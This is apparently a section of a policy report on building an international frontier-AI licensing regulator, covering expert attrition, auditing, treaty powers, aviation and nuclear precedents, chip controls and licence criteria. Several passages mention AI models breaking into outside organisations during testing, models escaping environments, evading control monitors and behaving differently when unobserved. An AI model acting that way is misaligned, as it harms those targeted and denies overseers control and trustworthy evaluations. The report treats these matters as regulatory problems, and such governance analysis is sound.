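Suppose the regulator starts with 100 people who have trained frontier models, a fifth of those remaining leave each year, and it finds no one with the same experience to replace them. After one year 80 remain, after two years 64, and after five years about 33 (100 × 0.8^5).

What those 33 people know also goes out of date. If a quarter of it does so each year, which is an invented figure, 24% is still useful after five years (0.75^5). With a third of its original experts left, the regulator would therefore have about 8% of its original expertise (0.33 × 0.24).

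Halving departures to 10% a year would raise the 8% to 14%. Halving the rate at which knowledge ages would raise it to 17%, and doing both would raise it to 30%. Recruitment would help more. If the regulator replaced everyone who left each year with people fresh from a licensee, it would always have 100 experts, and after five years their combined knowledge would be worth about 54% of what the first 100 knew at the start. The example probably overstates how fast knowledge ages, since staff who test new models and read training records keep learning.

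The departure rate is also an assumption, but some public employers come close to setting it in their contracts. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act, offers new enforcement staff one-year contracts that it can extend to six years in total, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). If everyone stayed the full six years and start dates were evenly spread, about 17% would still have to leave each year.

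### What governments had built by 2026

No government has had a lead in frontier AI, so there is no case of one losing it. The EU's AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) show how much expertise a public body can build from nothing while competing for staff with the companies it monitors. Most of the figures in the table come from three sources: AISI's *Director AISI*, a job advertisement from June 2026; a parliamentary reply reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*; and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from 2025.

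| | AI Security Institute | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in mid-2026 | About 200, over 100 of them technical | Over 140, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit |
| Early funding | £100 million | €46.5 million |
| Pay | £65,000 to £145,000 for most offers in one senior technical role | $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025 advertisements, with little tax to pay |
| Access to models | By agreement with developers | By legal right since August 2026 |

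Within three months of opening in 2023, AISI had hired people with at least 50 years of combined experience in frontier laboratories, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. It could hire people of nearly any nationality and pay more than normal civil service rates. In August 2025 it had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical. The total has therefore apparently fallen while the technical team has grown, unless the two figures count people differently.

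AISI has also become good at testing. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. SiliconANGLE reported that AISI's testers found a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards within hours of getting access. Researchers around the world use AISI's testing software, and it has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 outside teams.

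AISI trains no frontier models, so its record is good evidence that skill in testing doesn't depend on running a frontier laboratory. But AISI has recruited from industry, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, and its record doesn't show that the skill would last without such recruits. Leung later advised the prime minister and became AISI's vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

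The AI Office has had the opposite problem, with strong powers but too few people. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine companies up to 3% of their global turnover. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted only 36 people in the unit that would do this work. The office still sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after gaining these powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). New York Times reporting found that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

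Hiring in Brussels takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is an unwritten wish to balance the 27 nationalities. The post of head of AI safety was empty from the office's creation until Matthieu Delescluse's appointment, which MLex reported. The Commission hopes to fill about 40 more enforcement posts during 2027, if the budget allows. The deadline for expressing interest was in September 2026, so some recruits may wait more than a year to start. Eight think tanks have asked for a team of 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). An international regulator could easily have the same trouble, since its member states would want their own nationals on the staff.

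Neither body appears to publish its turnover rate. Some specialists have moved between the two, including Friederike Grosse-Holz, who left AISI for the AI Office, and at least two people who went the other way in 2025. Departures to AI companies are harder to count because public bodies announce new hires but rarely departures.

### Paying, borrowing and keeping people

The simplest remedy is to pay specialists more than civil service scales allow. Technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, according to Transformer. Paying 100 specialists $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, compared with $12 million at the top of the AI Office's advertised range. That is a lot for a public body, about three quarters of AISI's initial funding, but less than 3% of the $4.4 billion a year estimated earlier for a frontier laboratory. Governments would probably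 still find the salaries harder to defend in public than the much more expensive laboratory.

Higher pay cannot keep staff's knowledge current, so the regulator could also borrow engineers from licensees for a year at a time. They would bring recent experience of training models, but they would expect to return to their employers, so they should not review their own company's application or see a rival's secrets. Those two rules would exclude them from most casework. They could still teach staff and help draft general standards, though their employers would also like to influence those standards.

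The regulator can avoid some of this by sending its own staff to work inside licensees. In November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, suggested that independent experts who check developers could be "embedded within the AI labs" (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). METR's staff already work this way at Anthropic. An inspector who spends a year among a company's engineers learns a lot but may also come to like them too much, so the regulator should rotate its inspectors between companies.

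Waiting periods address movement the other way, from the regulator to licensees. A year's wait would stop an inspector from trading a favourable decision for an immediate job, and most of the secrets the inspector knew would lose value in the meantime. If the regulator paid a $120,000 salary during the wait, 20 leavers would cost it $2.4 million a year. The leavers would lose more, because each would give up $880,000 by waiting to start a job that pays $1 million a year. Good engineers would consider that loss before joining the regulator, which might have to raise pay to compensate. Six-year contracts make the problem worse, because everyone on them eventually has to look for another job.

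A shorter wait might be enough for most staff. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If rivals catch up that quickly in other abilities, many technical secrets will be out of date after six months. Officials who decide on licences should wait longer, because the main worry is that a company will promise them a job.

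### Staying in practice and in touch

Staff could keep training small models on the regulator's own computers, so their knowledge would go out of date more slowly. The work might also persuade engineers who like building things to stay. It would cost about $220 million a year, as estimated earlier.

Testers need access to models before release, when the regulator can still prevent harm. They will also need deeper access as models improve, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. The EU's new powers leave a gap because the AI Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, so it was unclear how far the law covered the July break-in at Hugging Face. A licence should therefore cover a model from the start of training. Companies would have to lend engineers and computers for the tests, and each additional person with access would increase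 the risk of a model or a secret leaking.

Inspectors would learn from incident reports about failures they did not think to test for. Burnham wants developers to report incidents rapidly, and the AI Office can interview a company's employees and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to Fortune (2026). Reports are easy to collect, but interpreting them takes skilled people. Companies will report less if every report leads to a fine, so the regulator might treat prompt reports more leniently and punish concealment severely. By comparing reports from several companies, the regulator could find a common fault that no company would recognise alone.

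Outside evaluators can fill gaps in the staff. The European Commission has appointed a panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Sixty part-time advisers can cover more specialities than a small unit, and the regulator can replace them as the technology changes. But some evaluators will also want work from the developers, which would give them a conflict of interest. And if the regulator contracts out all its testing, its staff may lose the ability to recognise a bad test, so they should repeat some of the contractors' work themselves.

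Spending on pay mostly preserves experience in training models, access to models keeps testers in practice, and incident reports do the most to keep the regulator informed of current events. A regulator with a small budget should probably secure access first, because it costs the public little and even very good testers can do nothing without a model to test.

### AI systems as auditors

All of these remedies depend on people, and there may be too few. A specialist quoted in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* said that public bodies' spending and staffing on AI safety grow more slowly than private research. Developers are also using AI to build their next models. AISI's directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that capabilities could advance faster than people's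 ability to oversee and control them, though they stressed their uncertainty. A regulator that relied only on people could fall further behind every year, even if nobody resigned.

AI systems could do much of the regulator's work. They could read all the records of a training run, when human inspectors might manage only a small sample, and detect when a data centre had used more computation than its licence allowed. They could also try thousands of attacks on a model's safeguards, or check each claim in a safety case against the evidence. If the regulator gave them the consortium's records of failed training runs, they could preserve some of the experience that departing engineers would otherwise take with them.

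The best system for this work may belong to a licensee, and events in June 2026 showed how quickly a public body can lose access to such a system. On 12 June the US government told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then switched off both models for every customer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). A member of the House of Lords said the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. AISI also lost access, according to The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models*. The US Commerce Department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports.

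SiliconANGLE reported that the order was believed to be connected to the weakness AISI had found in Fable 5. If so, AISI's testers lost access to the model partly because their testing had succeeded. A regulator that used Fable 5 to audit other companies would have lost its auditing tool for all of them at once. A contract with Anthropic would not have prevented this, because the order came from the company's home government.

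Losing access is the most visible danger, but there are others. If the regulator sends its questions to a licensee's servers, the licensee may be able to work out what the regulator is investigating. The licensee could also change the model between two audits, or the model might be biased toward its maker's products over a rival's. A regulator can also come to depend on licensees for money. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory. That may be good for biosecurity, but a licensing body should not need such gifts from its licensees.

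The regulator would reduce these dangers too if it ran its own copies of several licensees' models, as suggested earlier for its security work. It should keep the copies in more than one country and never rely only on a company's own model to audit that company. Member states would also have to promise not to block the regulator's use of models made in their territory.

A second auditor helps less if it misses the same flaws as the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two AI auditors misses 20% of serious flaws. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 4%. But if 10% of all flaws are invisible to both, perhaps because their makers used similar training data, and their other mistakes are independent, both miss about 11%. The regulator could estimate this overlap by planting known flaws in small models and comparing what each auditor finds. It should choose auditors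 that miss different flaws, even if one is slightly weaker.

Open-weight models are a useful reserve, because no company or government can switch off a copy that the regulator already holds. AISI's finding suggests that they would be several months behind, at least in hacking. That lag would matter little for reading records but could matter a great deal for testing a model with a new ability. If the regulator forbids companies to publish the weights of dangerous models, the best open model will fall further behind, and the regulator will have even more need of its own copies of licensed models.

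The regulator would still need people who can tell when an AI auditor is wrong. It could have them examine one application in ten without AI help and then compare their findings with the AI's. This would be slow, and they would often miss things the AI found. But if they could no longer follow the AI's explanation of what they had missed, the regulator would know it needed to hire or retrain people before relying on the AI any further.

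## Obtaining legal authority over states and companies

The consortium can stop a training run in its own laboratory because it employs the engineers and controls the computers. It has no such control over other laboratories. A company can refuse entry to the consortium's inspectors, however expert they are, unless a law requires it to admit them.

This matters little during the monopoly, when cloud companies can block every outside training run above the threshold. Once the consortium grants its first licence, cloud companies have to know who may train what, with how much computation and until when. The consortium also loses the control it had as the only lawful builder, when it could decide how frontier models were built by building them its own way.

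The states therefore have to replace the ban on everyone but the consortium with a ban on everyone without a licence before the first licence takes effect. If the old ban lapsed in one country before its parliament passed the new one, companies there could train whatever they liked in the meantime.

### Seven powers the treaty must add

Treaties usually bind states rather than companies. In many countries, including the UK, a treaty doesn't give inspectors the right to enter a private building until parliament passes a law allowing it. Each power in the table therefore needs a clause in the treaty and a matching law in every member state. The powers listed are inferred from the proposals and precedents already described.

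| Power | What the treaty should provide | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on unlicensed training | A ban above a compute threshold that also covers research and internal use | Companies have no reason to apply for a licence |
| Right to license | Authority to grant, refuse and suspend licences that national courts recognise | A friendly ministry issues its own permit |
| Entry to data centres | Visits at short notice, including to sites nobody has declared | Inspectors see what the company chooses to show |
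| Access to models and records | Tests from the start of training, chip logs and interviews with staff | The regulator relies on the company's summary |
| Power to halt a run | Orders that take effect at once, with any appeal heard afterwards | The run finishes before the argument does |
| Penalties | Fines that grow while a refusal lasts, and loss of the licence | Refusing is cheaper than complying |
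| Duty on states to enforce | A deadline for courts, police and customs to act, and consequences if they do not | The other six powers depend on each government's goodwill |

Letting inspectors into data centres will probably cause the most resistance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recounts that the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared for its trade secrets. Belfield suggests that inspectors could check only randomly chosen chips, to see whether anyone had tampered with their monitoring devices.

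Inspectors can detect tampering by checking a small sample of chips. If a company has tampered with 5% of its chips, a random check of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95). But the inspectors have to choose the chips themselves and know that the data centre exists.

### Licensing companies or certifying states

The treaty could give these powers directly to the international regulator, which would then receive companies' applications, set licence conditions, send its own inspectors and fine companies that broke the rules. The Seabed Authority works roughly like this. It signs contracts with mining companies, though each also needs a member state to sponsor it.

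National regulators could instead license companies, while the international body judges the regulators. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. To qualify, a country might have to license models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Licensed data centres could not rent their chips to unlicensed developers and would have to report any customer training a frontier model.

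Certified countries would refuse products made with an uncertified country's AI, and could stop selling that country advanced chips. In a stronger version of the plan, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own law to get a certificate. Punishment would then be the default, and governments that wanted to spare a violator would have to organise to change the rules. Trager and colleagues admit that this version would be harder to launch. If one key state left, others might follow until only the weaker version remained or the whole plan collapsed.

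One study found that treaties with trade provisions are much more likely to achieve their aims. This may be partly because governments attach trade penalties mainly to treaties they already intend to keep.

A strong argument for certification is that it protects secrets. International inspectors who studied the leading companies closely enough to judge their safety would learn how to build the models, and might pass that knowledge on to other countries. If national regulators did the inspections, the secrets would stay within the country. Countries too small to run their own regulator could ask the international body to inspect their companies for them.

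Certifying governments instead of companies saves work in aviation, where no international body could inspect every airline. It would save much less in frontier AI, where Belfield expects regulation to concentrate on five to ten companies. A converted regulator that only audited governments would also waste its main advantage, staff who can judge models themselves.

### How aviation audits work

The model for certification is the audit programme of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which audits governments rather than airlines. Its auditors use a standard set of questions about eight elements of a country's safety system, including its aviation law, its inspectors' qualifications, its licensing and how it resolves safety problems. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. Between audits, ICAO can demand information by a deadline,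 and an incomplete or late reply can count against the country. By January 2025, ICAO had checked 187 countries.

The score gives every question the same weight. A country with 95 satisfactory answers out of 100 would score 95% even if one of the other five showed that nobody could ground a dangerous airline. ICAO therefore has a separate warning, called a significant safety concern, for a country that lets an operator keep flying below minimum standards when this poses an immediate safety risk. ICAO sends the details to all its member states and publishes a red flag beside the country's name if the problem is not fixed quickly. ICAO cannot ground planes itself, so other governments decide how to respond.

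In Thailand, for example, an audit in January 2015 found a shortage of technical staff. After ICAO issued a warning in March, several countries, including China, Japan and South Korea, restricted Thai airlines, according to TravelMole's *Thai aviation safety is downgraded* (2015). ICAO gave Thailand the red flag in June. The United States assesses for itself whether other countries meet ICAO's standards, as the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* explains. It downgraded Thailand later that year, just after Thai Airways had closed its last American route. Thai airlines could keep existing American routes but not open new ones, ch-aviation's *US FAA downgrades Thailand to Category 2* reported.

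The Thai government responded by dividing its Department of Civil Aviation, which had both regulated aviation and run airports. A new authority took over regulation, hired technical staff and made every international airline reapply for its certificate. ICAO removed the flag in October 2017, which meant only that Thailand had dealt with the urgent dangers. Its score had risen only from 34.20% to 41.46%, and 463 of the original 572 findings remained, according to CAAT's *ICAO Effective Implementation Score of Thailand increased to 65.07% after ICVM* (2019). The score reached 65.07% in 2019.

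Pressure from other countries therefore made a government reorganise its regulator and adopt the kind of structural separation discussed earlier. But the red flag came about five months after the audit. The licensed training run in the earlier example lasts 174 days, so an AI regulator working at this pace would issue its warning when the run was nearly over.

Aviation audits also suggest that governments find it easier to pass safety laws than to enforce them. In audits from 2022 to 2024, countries scored an average of 68.67%, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. Of the eight elements audited, they scored lowest on resolving safety problems, at 57.14%. Ten audits or other checks were postponed at the request of the country concerned. An auditor of national AI regulators should therefore ask for evidence of a training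 run they have stopped or a company they have fined, as well as the statute that lets them do so.

Most of the countries that fail are small or poor. When ICAO lifted Thailand's red flag, the five countries that still had one were Djibouti, Eritrea, Haiti, Kyrgyzstan and Malawi, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *ICAO Lifts Thailand's Safety 'Red Flag'* (2017). Large countries can fail too, and the United States downgraded India in 2014 and Mexico in 2021. The United States has also accepted an audit of its own regulator. The Air Current reported that the auditors found no significant safety concern, so nobody knows how other governments would have responded to one.

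### What nuclear inspectors can and cannot do

The IAEA is closer to direct licensing because it sends inspectors into individual facilities, although it does not issue licenses. Under the usual agreement, a state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the records against their own measurements. They use cameras and seals to monitor the material between visits.

This system was poor at detecting undeclared work. In 1991 inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they were already visiting. The IAEA then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors access to undeclared places, usually at 24 hours' notice, but states can decline to sign it. They can also reject individual inspectors. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only at civilian facilities they have offered.

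A state can refuse inspections and leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as North Korea did. In 1992 samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. In 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, and the agency's board reported the refusal to the UN Security Council. A deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production for several years, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

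The inspectors had found the discrepancy and had the legal right to investigate it, but nobody made North Korea let them in. As Trager and colleagues point out, a referral to the Security Council sometimes leads to military action, but the process is slow and contentious. Each of the five permanent members can also veto a resolution to protect itself or its allies.

AI inspectors would also find diversion harder to detect than nuclear inspectors do, because copying a model leaves the original in place, while taking plutonium reduces the stock. Inspectors can measure the computation used to train a model much more reliably than they can count its copies.

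### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission is the best current example of a body with legal power over AI developers in other countries. It did not need American consent, because it regulates what companies sell in the EU, wherever they train their models. It can demand documents, evaluate models and, since 2 August 2026, restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

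The two maximums are equal for a company with a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could have to pay €1.5 billion, or about eleven days' revenue. It might pay that to finish a model that put it months ahead of its rivals. The threat of losing European customers would probably deter it more.

The Commission's first test concerns the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The office's first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the models ran in environments they could not escape.

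As of 6 December, the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The AI Act's research exemption may put these incidents outside the Commission's authority. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some lawyers doubt this because both break-ins happened during testing.

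The Commission's power also depends on companies wanting to sell in Europe. If a company trained a dangerous model in another country and used it only for its own research, the Commission would have no sales to restrict.

### When a powerful member's company refuses

Suppose the leading company in the most powerful member state has a licence for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Halfway through, inspectors arrive to test the model and the company refuses to let them in. It says the inspection would expose its trade secrets, and its government agrees.

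Under direct licensing, the regulator can suspend the licence that day. This makes the run illegal, but the chips keep working until somebody switches them off, and only the home government can send police to do that. The regulator can fine the company, try to collect the money from its assets in other member states, and ask those states to stop buying its products. These penalties apply to the company that broke the rules, while its domestic rivals keep their licences.

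Under certification, the international regulator would have no right to enter, so it would ask the national regulator to inspect the company and report the results. The company might accept this if its real worry was foreigners learning its secrets. If the national regulator also refused, the international body could withdraw the country's certificate. Every AI company in the country, including those that had cooperated, would then lose foreign customers and have a reason to press the government for a compromise. But other members might hesitate to impose such a large penalty over one inspection, particularly if their own businesses relied on that country's models.

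The voting rules could prevent either response. Under MacAskill's draft, for example, the United States has enough votes to block any measure against an American company. The treaty should bar a member from voting on cases that involve one of its own companies. Powerful states would dislike this rule, and some might refuse to join.

Aviation offers an encouraging precedent. In March 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, China, the EU and many other governments grounded the model while the US regulator still considered it safe to fly. The United States followed within days. Each government controlled its own airspace and could act without a vote. Governments could similarly block a foreign AI model from their markets, but this would not protect them from a model that escaped during training.

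The company's government could also declare that the training run is military. The EU's AI Act excludes systems sold only for military or national security purposes, and similar exclusions appear in other countries' laws, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The plan by Trager and colleagues also covers only civilian AI. If the treaty contained such an exclusion, the refusal would become lawful under either route. The states could exempt secret military uses of a model but still require a licence for every large training run, although nuclear-armed states would be hard to persuade.

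The two routes work better together. The regulator could license companies directly and also rate each government on whether it enforced the regulator's orders. A company that refused to comply would first lose its licence. If its government had not acted after, say, 30 days, trade restrictions would begin automatically. In the meantime, the regulator could let national inspectors run the tests while its own staff watched, which would show whether secrecy was the real objection.

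### Control over chips

Chips give the regulator a way to put pressure on an uncooperative country without relying on its courts. The supply chain for the most advanced chips runs through a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield thinks reports from only six companies would be enough to start a register of who owns these chips. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, the states in the supply chain could stop selling to any country that protected an unlicensed developer.

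A chip ban would do little about the training run already under way, because the company has the chips it needs. It would hurt the company later, when competitors bought the next generation. Belfield also acknowledges that a ban encourages smuggling, domestic chip-making and training methods that need fewer chips.

A faster method would be to build chips that need a regularly renewed digital certificate to work at full speed. If the regulator suspended a licence, it would stop renewing the certificates. The 200,000 chips in the earlier example do about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP a day. With 30-day certificates, the company could do up to 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP after its suspension, about a sixth of the licensed run. One-day certificates would limit it to one day's worth, but a fault at the regulator could then slow down every licensed data centre in the world. Manufacturers would also have to install this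 feature years before anyone needed it, and make it hard to remove.

Threatening to withhold chips works least well against the countries that control the chip supply. If the company that refuses is American, the other suppliers would have to withhold manufactured chips and chip-making machines from the United States, which could retaliate by cutting off foreigners' access to American models, as it did in June 2026. China already faces chip controls, so threatening to impose them is less effective. Chip controls would work best against a middle-sized country that imports its chips and has no frontier company, but such a country is the least likely to cause this problem.

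A treaty cannot make a powerful state obey if that state is willing to accept the consequences or leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice, and an AI treaty with the same notice period would let a state leave before a 174-day training run had finished. The states could require much longer notice and continue inspections until every run begun under a licence had ended. A government determined to leave could ignore these rules too, but the other members would learn of its intentions while they still had time to respond.

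## Writing and granting the first licences

If the regulator has no licensing procedure ready when unlicensed training becomes illegal in every member state, it will have to improvise, as the US government did in the summer of 2026. Two weeks after the government cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, but no statute set out what OpenAI had to show to get that approval. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the episode made government approval an established practice.

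A former monopolist with a laboratory could tilt every step of a licensing procedure towards its own models, often without refusing anybody.

### What needs a licence

The states first have to decide which models the rules cover. A fixed compute threshold soon goes out of date. Suppose the states want to license any model as capable as one that now takes 10^27 FLOP to train. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, developers can reach the same capability with about 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^26 after two. A threshold of 10^27 FLOP would not cover a model trained with either amount.

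Threefold is close to the best-known published estimate. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the computation language models need to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, or falling 2.8-fold a year. At that rate the model would need 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP after one year and 1.25 × 10^26 after two. But the estimate covers models only up to 2023, and progress has since accelerated. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has doubled its pace. If efficiency gains had done the same, the computation needed would halve every four months, or fall eightfold a year, and the model would need only 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP after two years.

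The threshold therefore has to fall, and somebody has to decide when. Forethought's draft treaty leaves that decision to the project itself. A project with its own laboratory could use that power to lower the threshold just before a rival started training. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and lets the regulator raise it but not lower it. This would spare smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, but more and more dangerous models would escape the rules. The U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have had the Commerce Secretary recommend changes to the definition at least every two years, based on what models could do. If progress is eightfold a year, a two-year-old threshold would be 64 times too high.

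A better arrangement might require developers to notify the regulator and submit to tests above a low compute threshold, and to get a licence once a model reaches a set score. The regulator could publish the compute thresholds several years ahead, based on an assumed rate of progress, and let an outside panel correct them, so that it could no longer adjust the threshold to catch one company.

A developer's size is a less reliable test. The July FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. A lower tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. A company has to meet both conditions, so one that spent $20 billion building AGI for its own use and sold nothing would be in neither tier.

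### Criteria that a competitor may apply

European judges have twice considered what a body must do if it authorises its own competitors. In Greece, nobody could hold a motorcycle race without the consent of ELPA, a motoring club that organised races itself and sold sponsorship for them. MOTOE, a non-profit association, applied in 2000 to hold its own races, never got ELPA's consent, and sued the Greek state. In 2008 the European Court of Justice held that a state may not give a competitor this power unless the power is subject to restrictions, obligations and review.

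The European Superleague case began in April 2021, when twelve leading football clubs announced a new competition. FIFA and UEFA, which govern world and European football, run their own competitions, and their rules required prior approval for new ones. Both bodies threatened to ban the clubs and players. In December 2023 the Court accepted that football's governing bodies may have reasons to require approval. But it held that a dominant body abuses its position if it requires approval without criteria and procedures that keep its decisions transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate. The Court did not decide whether the new league deserved approval.

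Both judgments draw on competition principles from the Belgian telephone case but are more lenient, because they let a competitor keep its power to approve if there are enough limits on that power. A converted regulator with a laboratory might therefore meet their standard. The judgments may not bind an international body, but negotiators could copy the four requirements into the treaty.

The regulator would have to publish its criteria and time limits before anyone applied, in order to be transparent. The criteria would also have to be objective, which means precise enough for a reviewer to check a decision against them. For the automation of AI research, for example, the limit might be 20 out of 40 set tasks.

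The Court counts as discrimination both different rules for different applicants and identical rules that a newcomer cannot in practice meet. Forethought's draft, for example, requires the project's own models to be impossible to steal, even in a cyberattack by a state. A consortium protected by nine founding governments might meet that standard, but a new company probably could not. Lowering it would be dangerous, so the regulator might have to offer newcomers space in a guarded data centre.

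Proportionality is the best protection against a regulator that requires its own laboratory's methods. Suppose the laboratory catches misbehaving models with detectors that read the models' internal activity, and the draft rules require every applicant to install these detectors. An applicant with a different monitoring system would have to rebuild it, perhaps for no gain in safety. The regulator could instead require a result, such as catching at least 99% of staged attempts to evade control. If none of 300 independent attempts gets past the monitor, the regulator can be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of attempts like these (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05).

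The words "like these" show why it is hard to write criteria while safety science is unsettled. The testers can stage only the attempts they think of, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. The regulator can probably write precise criteria for dangerous abilities, security and monitoring, but nobody can yet write a precise criterion for whether a capable model will behave well when it believes it is unobserved. For that question, the regulator can only publish the kinds of evidence it accepts, explain its judgement in each case, and treat its own laboratory's models the same way.

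Published criteria also help developers to train their models to pass. The regulator could announce the type of test and the pass mark but keep the tasks secret, as exam boards do. If engineers from the regulator's own laboratory helped to write the tasks, somebody else would have to write the test for that laboratory's models.

The regulator also has to choose between setting an absolute limit on risk and weighing risks against benefits. The U.S. House of Representatives text takes the second approach, defining a model as adequately safe if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under this test, the regulator could approve a useful model that a strict limit would block. But a biased official could adjust the estimate of benefits as well as the estimate of risk, since nobody can reliably measure the benefits of an unreleased model. An absolute limit would therefore be safer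 for a regulator that also runs a laboratory.

### Safety cases as evidence

A safety case is the developer's structured evidence that the risks are acceptable. It begins with a claim such as "this model will not cause a catastrophe while it trains in this data centre". The developer divides that claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. Operators of British offshore platforms have had to submit safety cases since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. The method suits AI because it lets developers use different designs, as long as each explains why its own is safe.

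Joshua Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases* (2024) describes four ways to argue that an advanced AI system is safe. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it would not cause one even if it could, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. Inability is the easiest to test, but that argument fails once models become capable enough. METR's October review accepted Anthropic's conclusion mainly on grounds of inability, so Anthropic will need a different argument for later models.

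A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors, partly because the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The regulator should therefore have some of its staff try to refute each case, and test the important claims itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says safety claims about AI still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select.

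Former laboratory staff should have to write down each objection and let the applicant answer it. A decision-maker from outside the laboratory can then judge whether the staff have found a flaw or only a difference from their own methods.

### From application to renewal

The regulator could accept applications at any time or in rounds with a common closing date. Rounds make it harder to move a favoured applicant up the queue, but companies may have to wait months for the next one. In either case, a biased regulator could keep declaring an application incomplete so that the time limit for deciding never starts. The regulator should get one chance, within two weeks, to ask for everything that is missing.

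Testing also needs a deadline, and it is hard to decide what should happen if the regulator misses it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework under which a US government centre must test each model before release, but developers may go ahead if it does not finish in time. The requirement then works only if the centre has enough staff and equipment to finish on time. If developers instead needed an answer before they could get a licence, a regulator with its own laboratory could block a rival by doing nothing. One compromise would keep the rival's model on hold but have outside evaluators assess it at the regulator's expense. The regulator's laboratory could not release anything comparable in the meantime.

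People with no duties in the laboratory should decide whether to grant each licence, and give written reasons. They also have to set conditions, such as a limit on computation, a named data centre, or release to a few customers first. Conditions can hurt a rival as much as a refusal. If the laboratory keeps all its chips on one site, a rule against training across several sites does not affect it but may exclude a competitor. Setting the same standard conditions for everyone, and giving reasons for any additions, would reduce this danger.

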